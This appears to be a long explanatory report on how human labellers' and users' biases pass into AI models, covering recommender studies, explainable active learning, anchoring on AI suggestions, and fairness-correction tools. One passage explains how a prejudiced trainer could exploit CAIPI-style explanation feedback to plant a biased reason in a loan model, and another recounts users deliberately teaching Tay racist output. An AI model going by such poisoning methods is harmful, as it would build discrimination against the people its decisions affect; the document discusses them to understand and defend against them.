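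In the second experiment, people's choices showed no clear favouritism, and the estimate of it was slightly smaller for those in a hurry. But both algorithms favoured the men's own group, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more. Agan and colleagues see this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal and magnify a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. The algorithm could instead have learned a chance pattern. An algorithm consistently applies whatever pattern it has learned, so its rankings can show a clear gap even if another sample of participants would have produced none. If so, the people whose recommendations it ranks lower are no better off, but the result is weaker evidence about the effect of haste.

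### Two Facebook algorithms

The same researchers looked for this pattern in two Facebook algorithms. News Feed orders friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 US users, people reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The theory therefore predicts more bias in News Feed.

In the main test, 662 American users shared their screens while research assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of the people who wrote them. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts they wanted to see equally, those from friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. In People You May Know, which 436 of the users also opened, the researchers found no such gap and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

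They repeated the study with 200 users in India and compared Hindus with Muslims. Posts from people of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher in News Feed. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but because the sample was smaller, the result was also consistent with a gap of up to 0.84 places.

These results support the theory only indirectly. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of users' decisions, and the researchers could not see what data Facebook trained them on. The ratings also differed, because users rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. News Feed might also favour close friends, who are often of the same race. The gap remained when the researchers excluded family members, but close friendship could still explain it.

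A smaller comparison shows how much people's behaviour can differ from what they say they want. Among the ten posts users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from people of their own race. The share was 50.5% among the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% among the ten posts users had most recently reacted to or commented on. None of the 50 people whom the researchers asked about the purpose of the study mentioned race, which makes it less likely that users hid a preference for their own race when they rated the posts.

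Agan and colleagues call the combined effect a "double penalty" because the algorithm ranks out-group posts lower and users then skip more of those they see. If the algorithm learns from these choices, the penalty could grow.

### Would a notice reduce prejudice?

It is doubtful that a training notice would make people think more. If the 2025 experiments are right that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI, a notice could leave favouritism unchanged or even increase it, although the two sets of studies together seem to suggest that it would reduce prejudice by making people think.

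A notice might still work by giving people a reason to be fair, as it seems to do in the ultimatum game, where an offer of $2 out of $10 is obviously unfair. But the favouritism in the film experiment, about three percentage points, changes less than one film per person, so participants would have had little chance of noticing it in their own choices. A notice about training would tell them that their choices matter, but not what to correct. The notes in the dialect experiment, by contrast, gave labellers a fact about each tweet that could change its meaning.

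People can also use their influence to teach prejudice. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The users did this because they knew they could influence the chatbot. Ultimatum game players largely agree that a $2 offer is unfair, but people who disagree about how to treat a social group may try to teach a model opposite lessons.

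A direct test would be to repeat the film experiment, tell half the people in each time condition that their choices will train a recommender, and train a separate algorithm on each group's choices. The test would need about 1,500 people in each group being compared to reliably detect a change of 1.7 points, judging by the margins of error in the second film experiment.

Agan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require users to change their behaviour. A platform could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see certain items, find where their clicks differ from their answers, and correct its rankings for everyone. It could also compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and use the difference to estimate the bias. Neither method would remove a prejudice that people hold on reflection, and deliberate choices, such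 as votes on chatbot answers, can also be biased.

### When better behaviour makes worse data

Even if a notice did make people behave more fairly, their choices would be a less accurate record of what they normally do. Treiman gave GovTech the example of drivers who take extra care because they know they are training a self-driving car. In a city where people often speed through yellow lights, a car trained on the careful driving might stop when the driver behind expects it to keep going.

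The same problem can arise in the ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer is splitting $10, and responders normally accept a $3 offer 75% of the time and a $5 offer 95% of the time. The proposer earns more on average by offering $3 (0.75 × $7 = $5.25) than by offering $5 (0.95 × $5 = $4.75). If people who know they are training an AI accept the $3 offer only 60% of the time, the AI learns that this offer earns $4.20 on average, so it will propose an even split. Its trainers have made it fairer, but with people who behave as usual, it now earns 50 cents less per round than it would by offering $3.

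Whether this extra care is a fault in the data depends on what the model is for. Careful choices may be better examples for a model that decides how to treat people, but they make predictions of how people will behave less accurate. For example, a model of how landlords treat applicants would underestimate discrimination if the landlords discriminated less than usual while supplying the data.

People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which users changed what they engaged with to influence later recommendations. A listener may skip a "guilty pleasure" song to avoid hearing too many like it. If an algorithm treats the skip as dislike, its model of the listener's taste will be wrong, although it may still produce the playlist they wanted.

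If only some people read a notice that their choices will train a model, the data will mix altered choices with ordinary ones. Suppose a fifth of users read the notice and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 50%. The overall rejection rate is then 54%, which describes neither group. A developer could separate the groups by recording who opened the notice, but would also need to know who had read one in the past, because the change in behaviour can outlast the training.

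## Showing labellers the model's reasons while they label

Labellers who know their choices will train a model still cannot see what it has learned from them. As they work, a developer could show them the model's current answer to each example and the reasons for it. A labeller might then notice that one of the reasons is a person's sex or race. But seeing the model's answer might also make the labeller more likely to accept it. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) proposed this way of labelling in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* and tested it on 36 people.

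### The income experiment

Active learning is a way to train a model with fewer labels. A program picks the examples likely to improve the model most, usually those with the least certain predictions. If a model gives three customers a 95%, 52% and 8% chance of having a high income, the program picks the customer at 52% for a person to label. It then retrains the model and picks the next example.

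Ghai and colleagues used profiles from the Adult dataset of US census records. Participants judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year, which is the dataset's original threshold of $50,000 adjusted for inflation. Each profile gave eight facts, including occupation, education, marital status, race and sex. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 12:

- The first group saw only the profile and gave a label.
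- The second group also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct.
- The third group saw the profile, the prediction and a feature attribution.

The attribution was a bar chart of the five features that mattered most to the prediction, with green bars for features that pointed to a high income and red bars for a low one. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds up the results. Each feature's bar showed its product, so the chart accurately displayed the largest parts of the sum. A separate bar showed the starting point of the sum, which was negative because most people earn less than $80,000. This confused some participants, one of whom objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the model had predicted less.

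Each participant labelled 20 profiles for an early model, which had started with only two labelled examples, and 20 for a late model, which had also learned from 200 correct census answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model: early | Agreed with the model: late | Matched the census: early | Matched the census: late | Model's final accuracy: early | Model's final accuracy: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
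| Profile only | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 80.4% |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Profile, prediction and reasons | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% | 64.0% | 80.3% |

In the early stage, people who saw the reasons agreed with the model 7.9 percentage points more often than people who labelled alone, a difference of one or two labels in 20. The first version of the paper found a significant difference between these two groups across both stages and attributed it to anchoring. Seeing the prediction may have caused much of this difference, since agreement also rose among people who saw the prediction without the reasons.

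The accuracy of the resulting models did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the late stage, participants also supplied only 20 of the model's 222 labels, so they could do little to change it.

Anchoring is a particular risk in active learning because people label the cases on which the model is least reliable. Suppose an early model wrongly predicts low incomes for women in executive jobs, and labellers working alone would correct it 70% of the time. If the display leads them to accept the model's answer without thinking in a fifth of cases, the share of correct labels falls to 56% (0.8 × 0.7), and the model can still recover, but more slowly. If they do so in a third of cases, the share falls to 47%. Most new labels then confirm the mistake, so collecting more of them does not help.

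The journal version of the paper adds that the effect of the reasons depended on how well people knew the task, as measured by their scores in 20 practice rounds. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the reasons made high scorers' labels more accurate but low scorers' labels less accurate. Low scorers also became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. This comparison involves only 24 people, so it is tentative.

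The journal version also reverses the first version's finding that people found the task less demanding when they saw predictions or reasons. In the journal version, people who saw the early model's reasons rated their mental effort at 3.00 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.08 for those who labelled alone. Neither version suggests that people agreed with the early model because they trusted it. Those who saw its reasons gave it an average trust rating of 2.42 out of 5, compared with 3.14 from those who labelled alone.

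### A labeller notices the weight on sex

Participants could comment on the model's predictions and reasons. Those who saw only a prediction wrote mostly about the features they thought should decide it, especially occupation. Those who saw the bar chart responded to what it showed, with 81 comments about how much weight a feature should have and 28 about adding or removing a feature or reversing its effect. One participant wrote, "not sure why females would be rated negatively", and another asked, "how is divorce a positive thing".

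The chart therefore showed that the model used sex, and at least one labeller noticed and questioned this. But the system did not use these comments to train the model. Labellers could only accept or reject the prediction, so someone who thought a woman probably earned less than $80,000 would accept that prediction even if they objected to one of the reasons for it.

Ghai and colleagues recorded each model's overall accuracy but did not compare its treatment of men and women, so it is unknown whether labellers who saw the reasons trained models that relied less on sex. They could have tested this by changing only the sex on each test profile and checking whether the prediction changed, as Collier did with an application form at St George's.

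The experiment also gave participants an incentive to keep the pattern that surprised this labeller. They received a document showing the share of people earning more than $80,000 for every value of every feature the model used, and the tenth whose answers best matched the census earned a $2 bonus. Women in the dataset are less likely to have high incomes, so a labeller could score better by treating being a woman as evidence of a lower income. The high scorers who benefited from seeing the reasons matched the census more accurately, but this doesn't show that they became less biased.

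The weight on sex may improve an estimate of how much customers earn. But a company that uses the estimate to decide who receives a good offer passes an existing inequality on to women who earn as much as men.

### How strongly suggestions pull

Two later experiments studied AI suggestions given without reasons. In the first, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) asked online workers to label excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community services in New York. There were 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. The published abstract reports 350 annotators across the whole study, but a longer version of the paper reports 410.

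Of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, 40% were applied by at least three of the five people when they worked without seeing its suggestions. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share applied by all five rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, though developers often take it as a sign that labels are reliable.

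Some of this increase may have been an improvement, since a list of suggestions can remind people of labels they would have overlooked. The excerpts had no independently established answers, so the experiment could not distinguish reminding from anchoring. However, workers who saw suggestions from another model, Llama, moved towards Llama's labels. The two models often disagreed, so both groups were probably not just moving towards the same correct answers.

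The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Without help, workers found only four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which made a rare motive look common.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both tests, but it scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. This is an extreme form of the problem with testing a model on its trainer's labels, because the model influenced the answers used to test it. If GPT-4's suggestions had been biased against a group, the labels people approved could have hidden the bias.

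The workers had little sign that anything was wrong. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They did not work faster, and they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as those who did not see suggestions.

In the second experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied which suggestions people correct. They asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly copied by an AI from company reports, against the original tables. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control where the mistakes appeared.

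The chance of catching a mistake depended heavily on its type. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes they had to apply the task's rules to recognise. A biased label is likely to be hard to catch for a similar reason. Nothing in an applicant's file visibly contradicts a low rating, so a reviewer has to work out what rating the person should have received.

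About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it more favourably let more errors through. Sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the top tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

The design of the form had a smaller effect. When participants had to enter the right number after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not see that people had become more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

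The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions changed people's judgements overall. To test whether first impressions matter, some participants were shown three correct suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones, but this made little difference to how they handled later suggestions.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues found similar results when people corrected a model's explanations (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, AAAI 2026). Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking the area a fictitious model had supposedly used to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. In the first of two experiments, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% during the session for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

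People's corrections were almost equally accurate in all three groups. The order of the errors had its clearest effect when a face was hard to see and the model's box was wrong. In those cases, the boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, participants thought the model had been updated between two sessions, and its performance in the first did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

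These results suggest that the order of a model's mistakes is a minor concern. They are weaker evidence about anchoring as a whole, because every participant saw a box. The task was also easier than judging a model's use of sex or race, in that anyone who can make out the face knows where the box belongs.

### Correcting the explanation itself

The labeller who objected to the weight on sex had no way to change it. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested how people respond to this. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed a program that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". Some saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some could correct the program's answers or tell it which words should matter, and others could give no feedback.

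When the program was only about 75% accurate, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People especially disliked seeing explanations without being able to give feedback. They generally expected the program to improve, even when they had given it no feedback. Someone who sees a biased reason may therefore assume, wrongly, that the system will learn from its mistake.

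Some systems let the trainer correct the model's reasons directly. In one method, CAIPI, the trainer first checks whether the model's answer is right. If it is, the trainer looks at the features behind it and marks those that should have decided the case. The program then makes several copies of the example, keeping the label and the marked features but changing the other features at random. Suppose a model correctly rejects a loan application because of low savings but also uses the applicant's postcode. The copies would have the same savings and different postcodes, and all would be labelled as rejections. When the developer retrains the model on these copies, postcode predicts the label less well, so the model relies on it less.

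Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, adapted this method to remove bias against women in credit applications. In each round, their system picks the applicant whose predicted credit rating is least certain, and the trainer checks the prediction. If it is right, the trainer sees a feature attribution and should mark it as biased if being a woman counted towards a bad rating or being a man counted towards a good one. The program then adds a copy of the applicant with the same label and the opposite sex, and retrains the model.

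For example, suppose the training data contain ten men and ten women with equally good finances, and a loan officer approved eight of the men but only six of the women.

| Training data | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 points |
| After adding two rejected men and two approved women | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | None |

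The two rejected men are copies of rejected women, and the two approved women are copies of approved men. The new data gives a model no basis for treating these men and women differently. Adding more copies of the same kind would create a gap in women's favour, so it matters that the system retrains after each correction. Once sex stops influencing the predictions, it should no longer appear among the reasons, so the trainer has nothing left to correct.

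Heidrich and colleagues tested the system on German credit records, using a program in place of a human user. The program supplied the correct label for each applicant and marked an explanation as biased whenever the applicant's sex had pushed the prediction in the unfair direction by more than a tiny amount. Over 100 rounds, it corrected about 35 labels and 30 explanations.

After the corrections, the model gave women a bad rating 4.5 percentage points more often than men, down from 8.9. The difference between women and men in how often it recognised good risks fell from 5.1 points to 3.0. These changes may involve few people. The test set had 300 applicants, of whom about 93 would be women if it matched the full dataset, so a 4.4-point change would be about four women. Some of the improvement could also have come from the corrected labels.

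The researchers compared their system with reweighing, an established method that changes how much each training example counts. They report that reweighing eliminated the gap in ratings but left women less likely than men to receive a good rating among both good and bad risks. These results are hard to reconcile, because women could have equal ratings overall only if a much larger share of women than men were good risks, and in this dataset the share is smaller. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the before-and-after results.

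The simulation shows that a model can become fairer when someone reliably identifies biased reasons, but not that real trainers would identify them. Ghai and colleagues' participants noticed features that surprised them, but a trainer who expects women to be worse borrowers might not be surprised by a weight against them.

Copying an applicant's record with the sex switched also leaves proxies in place. Suppose a loan officer rejected many women, and women in the data work part-time more often than men. The male copy of a rejected woman still works part-time and is still labelled as rejected. This gives the model another example linking part-time work to rejection, which could strengthen this indirect bias. To prevent that, the trainer would have to recognise part-time work as a proxy and correct for it too.

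### How a prejudiced trainer could use the same control

A trainer who can tell a model which reasons are legitimate can also give it prejudiced ones. If a model using CAIPI rejects a woman's loan application because her savings are low, a prejudiced trainer could agree with the rejection but mark her sex as the correct reason. The program would then make copies of her application that keep her sex and the rejection but randomly change her savings, income and job. Some of the copies would therefore show women with excellent finances being rejected. At ten copies per correction, 20 such corrections would add 200 of these examples to the training data.

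This would be more efficient than giving biased labels one at a time. It might also be harder to spot, because the trainer would not have changed any real decisions. The loan officer in the earlier example had to reject women to teach a model to reject them, but this trainer only has to agree with a justified rejection and give a bad reason for it.

FairCaipi is harder to misuse in this way because its copies change an applicant's sex only in the direction that should reduce the bias. A prejudiced trainer could still give false labels or leave biased explanations uncorrected. Heidrich and colleagues call such deliberate misuse active bias and distinguish it from passive bias, in which a well-meaning person fails to correct an unfair reason.

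The system is designed to calculate several measures of fairness before and after each round and warn the trainer if a correction, or a failure to make one, has made them worse. The warning could help a trainer who had overlooked a problem. A prejudiced trainer could ignore it, so a developer would also need to send it to somebody else.

Some of the measures, such as equal opportunity, can miss the bias if the same trainer supplied the labels. Comparing how often men and women receive good ratings does not depend on those labels, so it could still reveal the gap.

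### Changing the feedback that labellers receive

In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) changed the examples on which labellers received feedback, instead of showing them a model's reasons. They then trained models on the labels, so they could trace the bias from the labellers to the models.

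When people search for something rare, they become more inclined to answer that it is absent, so they miss more of the cases that do occur. This is the bias the researchers studied, and it has nothing to do with social groups. A majority vote does not necessarily help, because everyone is influenced in the same way. The researchers reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells, called blasts, in sets of images where only 10% were blasts. The students missed an average of 51.1% of them. Since most individual answers about blasts were wrong, majority votes missed even more, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

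The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants labelled blood cells. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed blasts. A third of the images participants saw came from a separate set with known answers, which the app used to give feedback and decide who won.

The researchers varied the share of blasts in this feedback set. It was 20% for some participants, the same as in the images that needed labels, and 50% for others, which raised the share across all the images they saw to about 30%. The researchers also had some participants answer yes or no and others use a slider to estimate the probability that a cell was a blast.

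Balanced feedback led participants to miss fewer blasts but raise more false alarms. They did not need to know about the bias or try to correct it. The notes about dialect in the tweet experiment worked similarly.

The probability estimates allowed a further correction. The researchers compared them with the known answers and used this formula to adjust them:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

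Here p is the original estimate, q is the adjusted one, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the known answers. For example, if α is 2 and β is 2.34, an estimate of 35% becomes 75%, while an estimate of 10% becomes only 11%. The formula can therefore correct for people underrating likely blasts without classifying every doubtful cell as a blast.

The researchers applied the formula first to each person's estimates and then to the average of nine people's estimates. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the first adjustment alone left the group missing about 55% of blasts. Adding the second reduced this to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The second adjustment was needed because the averages were too cautious. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between about 29% and 43% were blasts.

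To test whether these differences carried over to models, Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels and compared the results with medical specialists' judgements. When labellers gave yes-or-no answers and blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the labels missed 28% of blasts and the models trained on them missed 24%, so the models reproduced most of the labellers' bias. Models trained on labels from the balanced-feedback groups missed fewer blasts. Among the models from the 20% groups, those trained on the fully adjusted labels missed the fewest.

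This is much stronger evidence about models than the income experiment, because the researchers changed the labelling conditions and measured the bias both in the labels and in models tested against independent answers. But this bias arises from the task, and prejudice may respond differently. Someone who misses blasts because they are rare has no reason to resist feedback that shows the mistake, while someone with a low opinion of a social group may explain away the counterexamples.

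Feedback of this kind also requires answers that do not come from biased people. Specialists could supply them for blood cells, and census records for incomes. For hiring decisions or judgements about which posts are offensive, the only available answers may be other people's opinions. If those opinions are prejudiced, the feedback would teach labellers the same prejudice and reward those who learned it best.

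## Showing people a model of their own judgements

A person's prejudice is hard to find in a single decision but easier to find in a hundred. A model trained on someone's judgements combines them, so a developer could show the person what the model has learned and then ask for new judgements. This approach deals with judgements people have already made, whereas a notice that their choices will train an AI can change their behaviour in advance. It also differs from the bias charts that Daish and colleagues designed, which describe somebody else's model.

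Two teams have tested parts of this idea. One asked whether people recognise their own bias more easily when they think an algorithm made the decisions. The other fitted a model to each person's answers and showed that person the model's weights beside those of a fairer version.

### Rating Airbnb hosts

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) found that people see more bias in decisions they attribute to an algorithm than in their own, even when the decisions are identical. Its nine experiments had more than 6,000 participants in total and covered bias by race, gender, age and attractiveness.

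Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first experiment. Participants read fictional Airbnb listings, which gave an average star rating and the host's name, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers had chosen names that earlier research had found to be distinctively African American or White. Participants next read about a research finding on how a host's race might bias such ratings. They then looked at a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Different participants saw different things:

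- their own ratings, with a correct label
- their own ratings, with a label attributing them to an algorithm
- their own ratings, with a label attributing them to another person
- the ratings of a real algorithm, based on the participant's preferences.

Participants saw more bias when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm or another person. The researchers found the same pattern in later experiments with Airbnb hosts and drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the pattern also held among people who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women or Black participants.

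The argument depends on the false labels. A real algorithm can exaggerate the bias in the choices it learns from, as Agan and colleagues found with film recommendations, so someone who sees more bias in its ratings than in their own may be right. The false labels rule out that explanation because the two sets of ratings are the same.

People might also have recognised their bias but preferred not to admit it. To check this, the researchers offered some participants a cash bonus if their judgement of bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions. These participants could lose the bonus by denying an obvious bias, but they still saw less bias in their own decisions than in the algorithm's. However, the bonus rewarded agreement rather than accuracy. Two people can agree that a set of ratings looks racist even if the person who gave them was responding only to the stars.

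The experiments therefore show that the label changes how much bias people see, but not which judgement is closer to the truth. Participants had also just read how race might affect the ratings. Someone who receives a model's output without that prompt may not think about race at all.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to recognise bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and affects decisions in investing, medicine, human resources and law. According to the review, it arises because people use different evidence to judge themselves and others, and because they want to think well of themselves.

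Morewedge illustrates the difference in evidence with an all-male panel of speakers. The organiser remembers choosing the speakers, doesn't recall thinking about gender, and concludes that it played no part. An audience member doesn't know what the organiser was thinking and judges by the result. The organiser's reasoning fails if gender influenced the choice unconsciously, for example by affecting which names came to mind first.

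Presenting the ratings as an algorithm's removes both obstacles. People have no memory of innocent intentions behind an algorithm's ratings, so they have to look at the ratings, and they can call them racist without calling themselves racist. In one experiment, the participants most prone to the bias blind spot showed the largest difference between how they judged the algorithm and how they judged themselves.

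Participants thought that race was more likely to have influenced the algorithm than themselves, but that star ratings were equally likely to have influenced both. Self-esteem could explain this, since people aren't usually ashamed of preferring a home with good reviews. The difference in evidence could also explain it, because people remember looking at the stars.

Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on the participants' own decisions, so the effect does not depend on the decisions coming from a machine. Unlike another person's decisions, however, a model's can reproduce the viewer's own pattern of choices.

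People are also partly aware of their own biases. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, compared how much people thought various biases had influenced them with how much those biases actually had. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware. Some people who deny a bias are therefore probably right, and a model of their judgements that persuaded everyone they were prejudiced would mislead these people.

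A machine's label can also have the opposite effect. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people perceive bias differently in algorithms than in human decision-makers, which leads them to endorse stereotypes and makes them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. At St George's, many staff treated the selection program as unquestionable. The Airbnb participants had reason to be more critical, because the researchers had told them about a possible bias and asked them to look for it.

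### Whose ratings people corrected

In the final experiment, participants could correct ratings for bias. They were more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm than ratings they attributed to themselves, and their corrections reduced the actual bias in the algorithm's ratings.

This is evidence that people will act on a bias they have noticed, but the participants acted mainly on what they took to be the machine's bias. The result does not show that they would have rated the next host more fairly. Attributing the bias to an algorithm may make that less likely, because people who blame the software have no obvious reason to change their own habits.

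A developer might still benefit by replacing the original ratings in the training data with the corrected ones, much as reversing votes on refusals repaired a reward model. The researchers did not report retraining a model on the corrections. The developer would not need to deceive anyone, since people also saw more bias in the ratings of real algorithms. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge suggests using the findings to train people to overcome bias, but acknowledges that the work is at an early stage.

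### Fitting two models to one person

Recognising a bias does not tell someone how to judge differently. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that told employees about their unconscious gender biases and taught them how to manage stereotypes. Their attitudes improved, but they did not choose more women as mentors or top performers. Yang and colleagues wanted to show people both how they made their decisions and how they could make them more fairly.

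The system starts with a person's judgements of 100 profiles. In one task, the participant plays a landlord and predicts which applicants in the United States are among the top 20% of earners. In the other, the participant plays a lender's employee and picks out borrowers who are unlikely to repay. Each profile lists facts such as age and occupation beside a photograph of a face. The landlord's profiles come from the Adult census data and the lender's from German credit records, with some changes.

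The system fits a logistic regression to the person's answers. The resulting weights describe which features made this person more or less likely to predict, say, a high income. Yang and colleagues call this the student model. They then fit a second one, the teacher model, to the same answers but with a fairness constraint. In simplified form, training the teacher minimises:

disagreement with the person's answers + λ × selection gap

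The number λ controls how far the teacher may depart from the person's judgements to make the gap smaller. A gap of zero satisfies demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires the same proportion of each group to receive favourable decisions. The groups are White and non-White applicants in the income task, and men and women in the credit task.

The participant sees the same profile twice, once under "Your criteria" and once under "Fair criteria". In the income task, blue marks features that point to a high income, red marks features that point to a low one, and the display highlights the five features with the largest weights. The display is a feature attribution for a person's judgement, but it describes only the model that best imitates that person. Someone who combines features in a more complicated way than the model does may not recognise the result.

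The system also shows five profiles that the participant has already judged, with advice on how to judge them more fairly. In one example, the participant had predicted a low income for a 50-year-old Asian man who was self-employed, had 15 years of education and worked 50 hours a week, and the system advised predicting a high income.

To choose these profiles, the system simulates what the student model would learn from each of them in one step of training. For a logistic regression, the step is:

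new weights = old weights + η × (y − p) × x

Here x is the list of features, y is the recommended answer (1 for high income, 0 for low), p is the student's current estimate of the chance of a high income, and η is the step size. The system picks the examples that bring the new weights closest to the teacher's.

A small example shows how this works. Code race as +1 for White and −1 for non-White, and occupation as +1 for a professional and −1 for anyone else. The student has a weight of 0.6 on race and 0.4 on occupation, while the teacher has 0 and 1. The squared distance between them is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. With η at 0.5, two possible examples have these effects:

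| Example, with "high income" as the recommended answer | Student's estimate, p | New weight on race | New weight on occupation | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White professional | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| White professional | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The student can explain the White professional's high income by race or by occupation, so that example strengthens both weights and moves the student slightly further from the teacher. The non-White professional's high income counts against using race and in favour of using occupation, so the system would choose this example.

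The calculation assumes that people learn as a logistic regression does, by adjusting every weight slightly. A person might instead treat the example as an exception or draw a much broader lesson from it, so the best example for the simulated student may not be best for the person.

After seeing the guidance, the participant judges 20 more profiles and the system updates both models. This cycle happens five times before a final test of 100 profiles.

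### The comparison with two percentages

Yang and colleagues recruited people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 459 took the first test. The researchers kept only those whose selection gap favoured White applicants or men by at least 3 percentage points. They also excluded people whose own judgements were fairer than those of the model meant to be fair, a sign that the method does not always produce a model that is useful for teaching. The main experiment had 99 participants, 76 of whom did the income task.

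The researchers gave the full guidance to 49 participants. The other 50 saw only their own selection rates (for example, a high income predicted for 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of non-White people) and a note that closer rates meant fairer decisions. The guidance group also saw their own rates, so the comparison tested what the weights and examples added.

The selection gap shrank for many people in both groups. The groups did not differ significantly, so the fuller explanation had no detectable advantage over two percentages. Misunderstanding the colours is unlikely to be the main reason, because the guidance group had passed a test on how to read the charts.

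However, the features people said mattered most to their judgements changed significantly more with the guidance than with percentages alone. Participants listed up to five of these features before the experiment and again afterwards. The researchers measured the change as the share of all the different features a person named that appeared on only one of the two lists. If someone lists five features each time and three are the same, four of the seven different features appear on only one list, so the change is 4/7, or 0.57.

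People who received the guidance were also less confident that their decisions had been fair, and said more often that they had reconsidered what fairness requires. In written comments, 19 of the 49 identified a bias in the specific criteria they used, compared with three of the 50 who saw only percentages. One participant realised, after several corrections, that they had been basing their decisions on education and job title. Among those who saw just percentages, only one person reported changing their criteria, and many of the others just adjusted how many people they selected from each group.

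A change of criteria is not always an improvement. One participant in the guidance group wrote that the advice had led them to consider race, age and family structure. Another reversed their view of marital status because the system's criteria seemed convincing.

The difference in reasoning could still affect a model trained on the new judgements. For example, a landlord who underrates applicants born abroad could stop counting birthplace against them, or could keep doing so and accept more non-White applicants until the percentages match. Either correction closes the racial gap in the landlord's decisions. But if the landlord makes the second correction and a developer trains a model on those decisions without the race column, the model will still learn the penalty for foreign birth, and it can learn the extra allowance for race only through proxies. Yang and colleagues refitted their models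 after each round, but they reported the gaps in people's judgements, so the experiment does not show which display would produce better training data.

### Objections to equal percentages

Of the 50 people who saw only percentages, 14 strongly opposed the standard of fairness. One argued that anyone who could afford to pay should receive a favourable decision regardless of race, and that nobody should adjust the percentages. This is a serious objection to demographic parity in general. If 30% of one group and 20% of another had high incomes, a landlord could equalise the predictions only by making mistakes.

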